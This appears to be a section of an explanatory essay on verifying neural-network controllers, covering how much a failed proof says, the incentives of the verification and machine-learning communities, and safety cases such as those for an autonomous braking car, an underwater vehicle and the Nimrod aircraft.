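Suppose 90 of 100 controllers are safe, and a weak verifier proves 54 of the safe ones and none of the others. Of the 46 that remain unproved, 36 are safe, so a failed proof lowers the chance that a controller is safe only from 90% to 78%. A stronger verifier that proves 86 of the safe controllers leaves 14 unproved, of which 4 are safe, so a failed proof lowers the chance to 29%. An engineer who reports a failed proof should therefore also report how often the verifier succeeds on similar controllers that are known to be safe.

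Machine learning papers often report verified accuracy, which counts every unproved image as a failure. This is a cautious rule for a buyer, but a poor measure of the network. For the digit classifier described earlier, a better verifier raised verified accuracy from almost none of the images to most of them, although the network was the same.

A counterexample is much stronger evidence than an "unknown", since anyone can run the network on it. But Cordeiro and colleagues note that some counterexamples from the competition disappear when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Others are real but harmless, like the 35 that the Reluplex team judged acceptable.

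The risk of a failed proof can also distort design. If a customer accepts only controllers with proofs, engineers will choose networks that are easy to verify, and verified training can make networks much less accurate. De Millo and colleagues feared the same for software, and thought that programs kept tidy only to make them verifiable would fail especially badly. There seems to be no evidence that this has happened with learned controllers, perhaps because few customers demand proofs.

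### What each community rewards

MacKenzie's interviews are about program proofs, and nobody seems to have done a comparable study of neural network verification. The limited publication counts in the 2018 survey by Leofante and colleagues show when interest rose but not why. Any account of the social causes is therefore partly inference.

The verifier competition gives points for proofs and counterexamples, but not for choosing a property that matters. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the field has put efficient algorithms first and treated specification languages as secondary or unimportant. The competition probably reinforces this, because a team can improve its ranking with a faster algorithm but not with a better requirement.

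Machine learning researchers compete on shared data sets, and a fixed limit on the change per pixel suits that format because it gives one number per method, which is easy to put in a table. This probably helps explain why small changes remained the standard problem after Gilmer and colleagues criticised them. They suggested that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than as security.

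The two communities also developed different remedies for unreliable results. Goodfellow and Papernot worried that a new defence might look strong only because a researcher had tested it with a badly written attack, so they published CleverHans, a library of standard attacks. Verification researchers check the answers of rival tools for contradictions, and some now produce proofs that another program can check.

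Formal methods researchers are also divided among themselves. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, which brought together people from two workshop series, reports that the series on formal methods often lacks industrial-scale use cases, while participants in the series on agents and robots tend not to know what current formal methods can do.

The two camps do talk to each other. Goodfellow and Papernot thank Marta Kwiatkowska for spotting a wrong colour in their animation. Cordeiro and colleagues, who build verifiers, write that automated testing currently handles the code that actually runs a network better than software verifiers do, though it can't prove the code correct.

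### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

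For the braking car at 20 metres per second, part of a safety case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network brakes as required at every distance | Proof by a verifier | Rounding, bugs in the verifier |
| A car that brakes this way stops in time | Algebra, measurements of the brakes | Ice, worn tyres |
| The camera overestimates distance by at most 16% | 2,995 test approaches | Rare errors, untested weather |
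| The car detects when these assumptions fail | Run-time monitor, tested with injected faults | Changes that no sensor measures |

This layout makes several of the disputes above easier to handle. The proof only has to support one claim. Worst-case evidence and measured rates can both appear, each where it fits. A missing row, such as brake delay, is also easier to notice than in a pile of test reports.

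Researchers have built such arguments for real machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables on the seabed, where it has no GPS and only partial knowledge of the currents. Its developers broke down the mission in Goal Structuring Notation, verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the closed loop, and added run-time monitoring. Another team used 20 formal requirements to study a robot arm that grasps space debris. Its monitors detected faults the team injected, but some requirements that had looked fine in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

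Mainstream AI safety researchers have also taken up safety cases. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI. A developer could argue, for example, that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would stop it. Such arguments rest mostly on evaluations, since no one can prove these claims.

Overall confidence is harder to judge than confidence in each claim. If engineers are 95% sure of each of the four claims about the car, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%. The table also can't show a hazard that nobody thought of.

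People who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Leveson, who had defended program verification against Fetzer, has since warned that safety cases invite this kind of confirmation bias. She recommends that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

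Regulators and the people who share the road have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Engineers can use proofs and tests to defend a figure such as one crash in 10 million approaches, but that evidence can't settle whether the figure is low enough. For a fleet that makes a million approaches a day, it means a crash every ten days.
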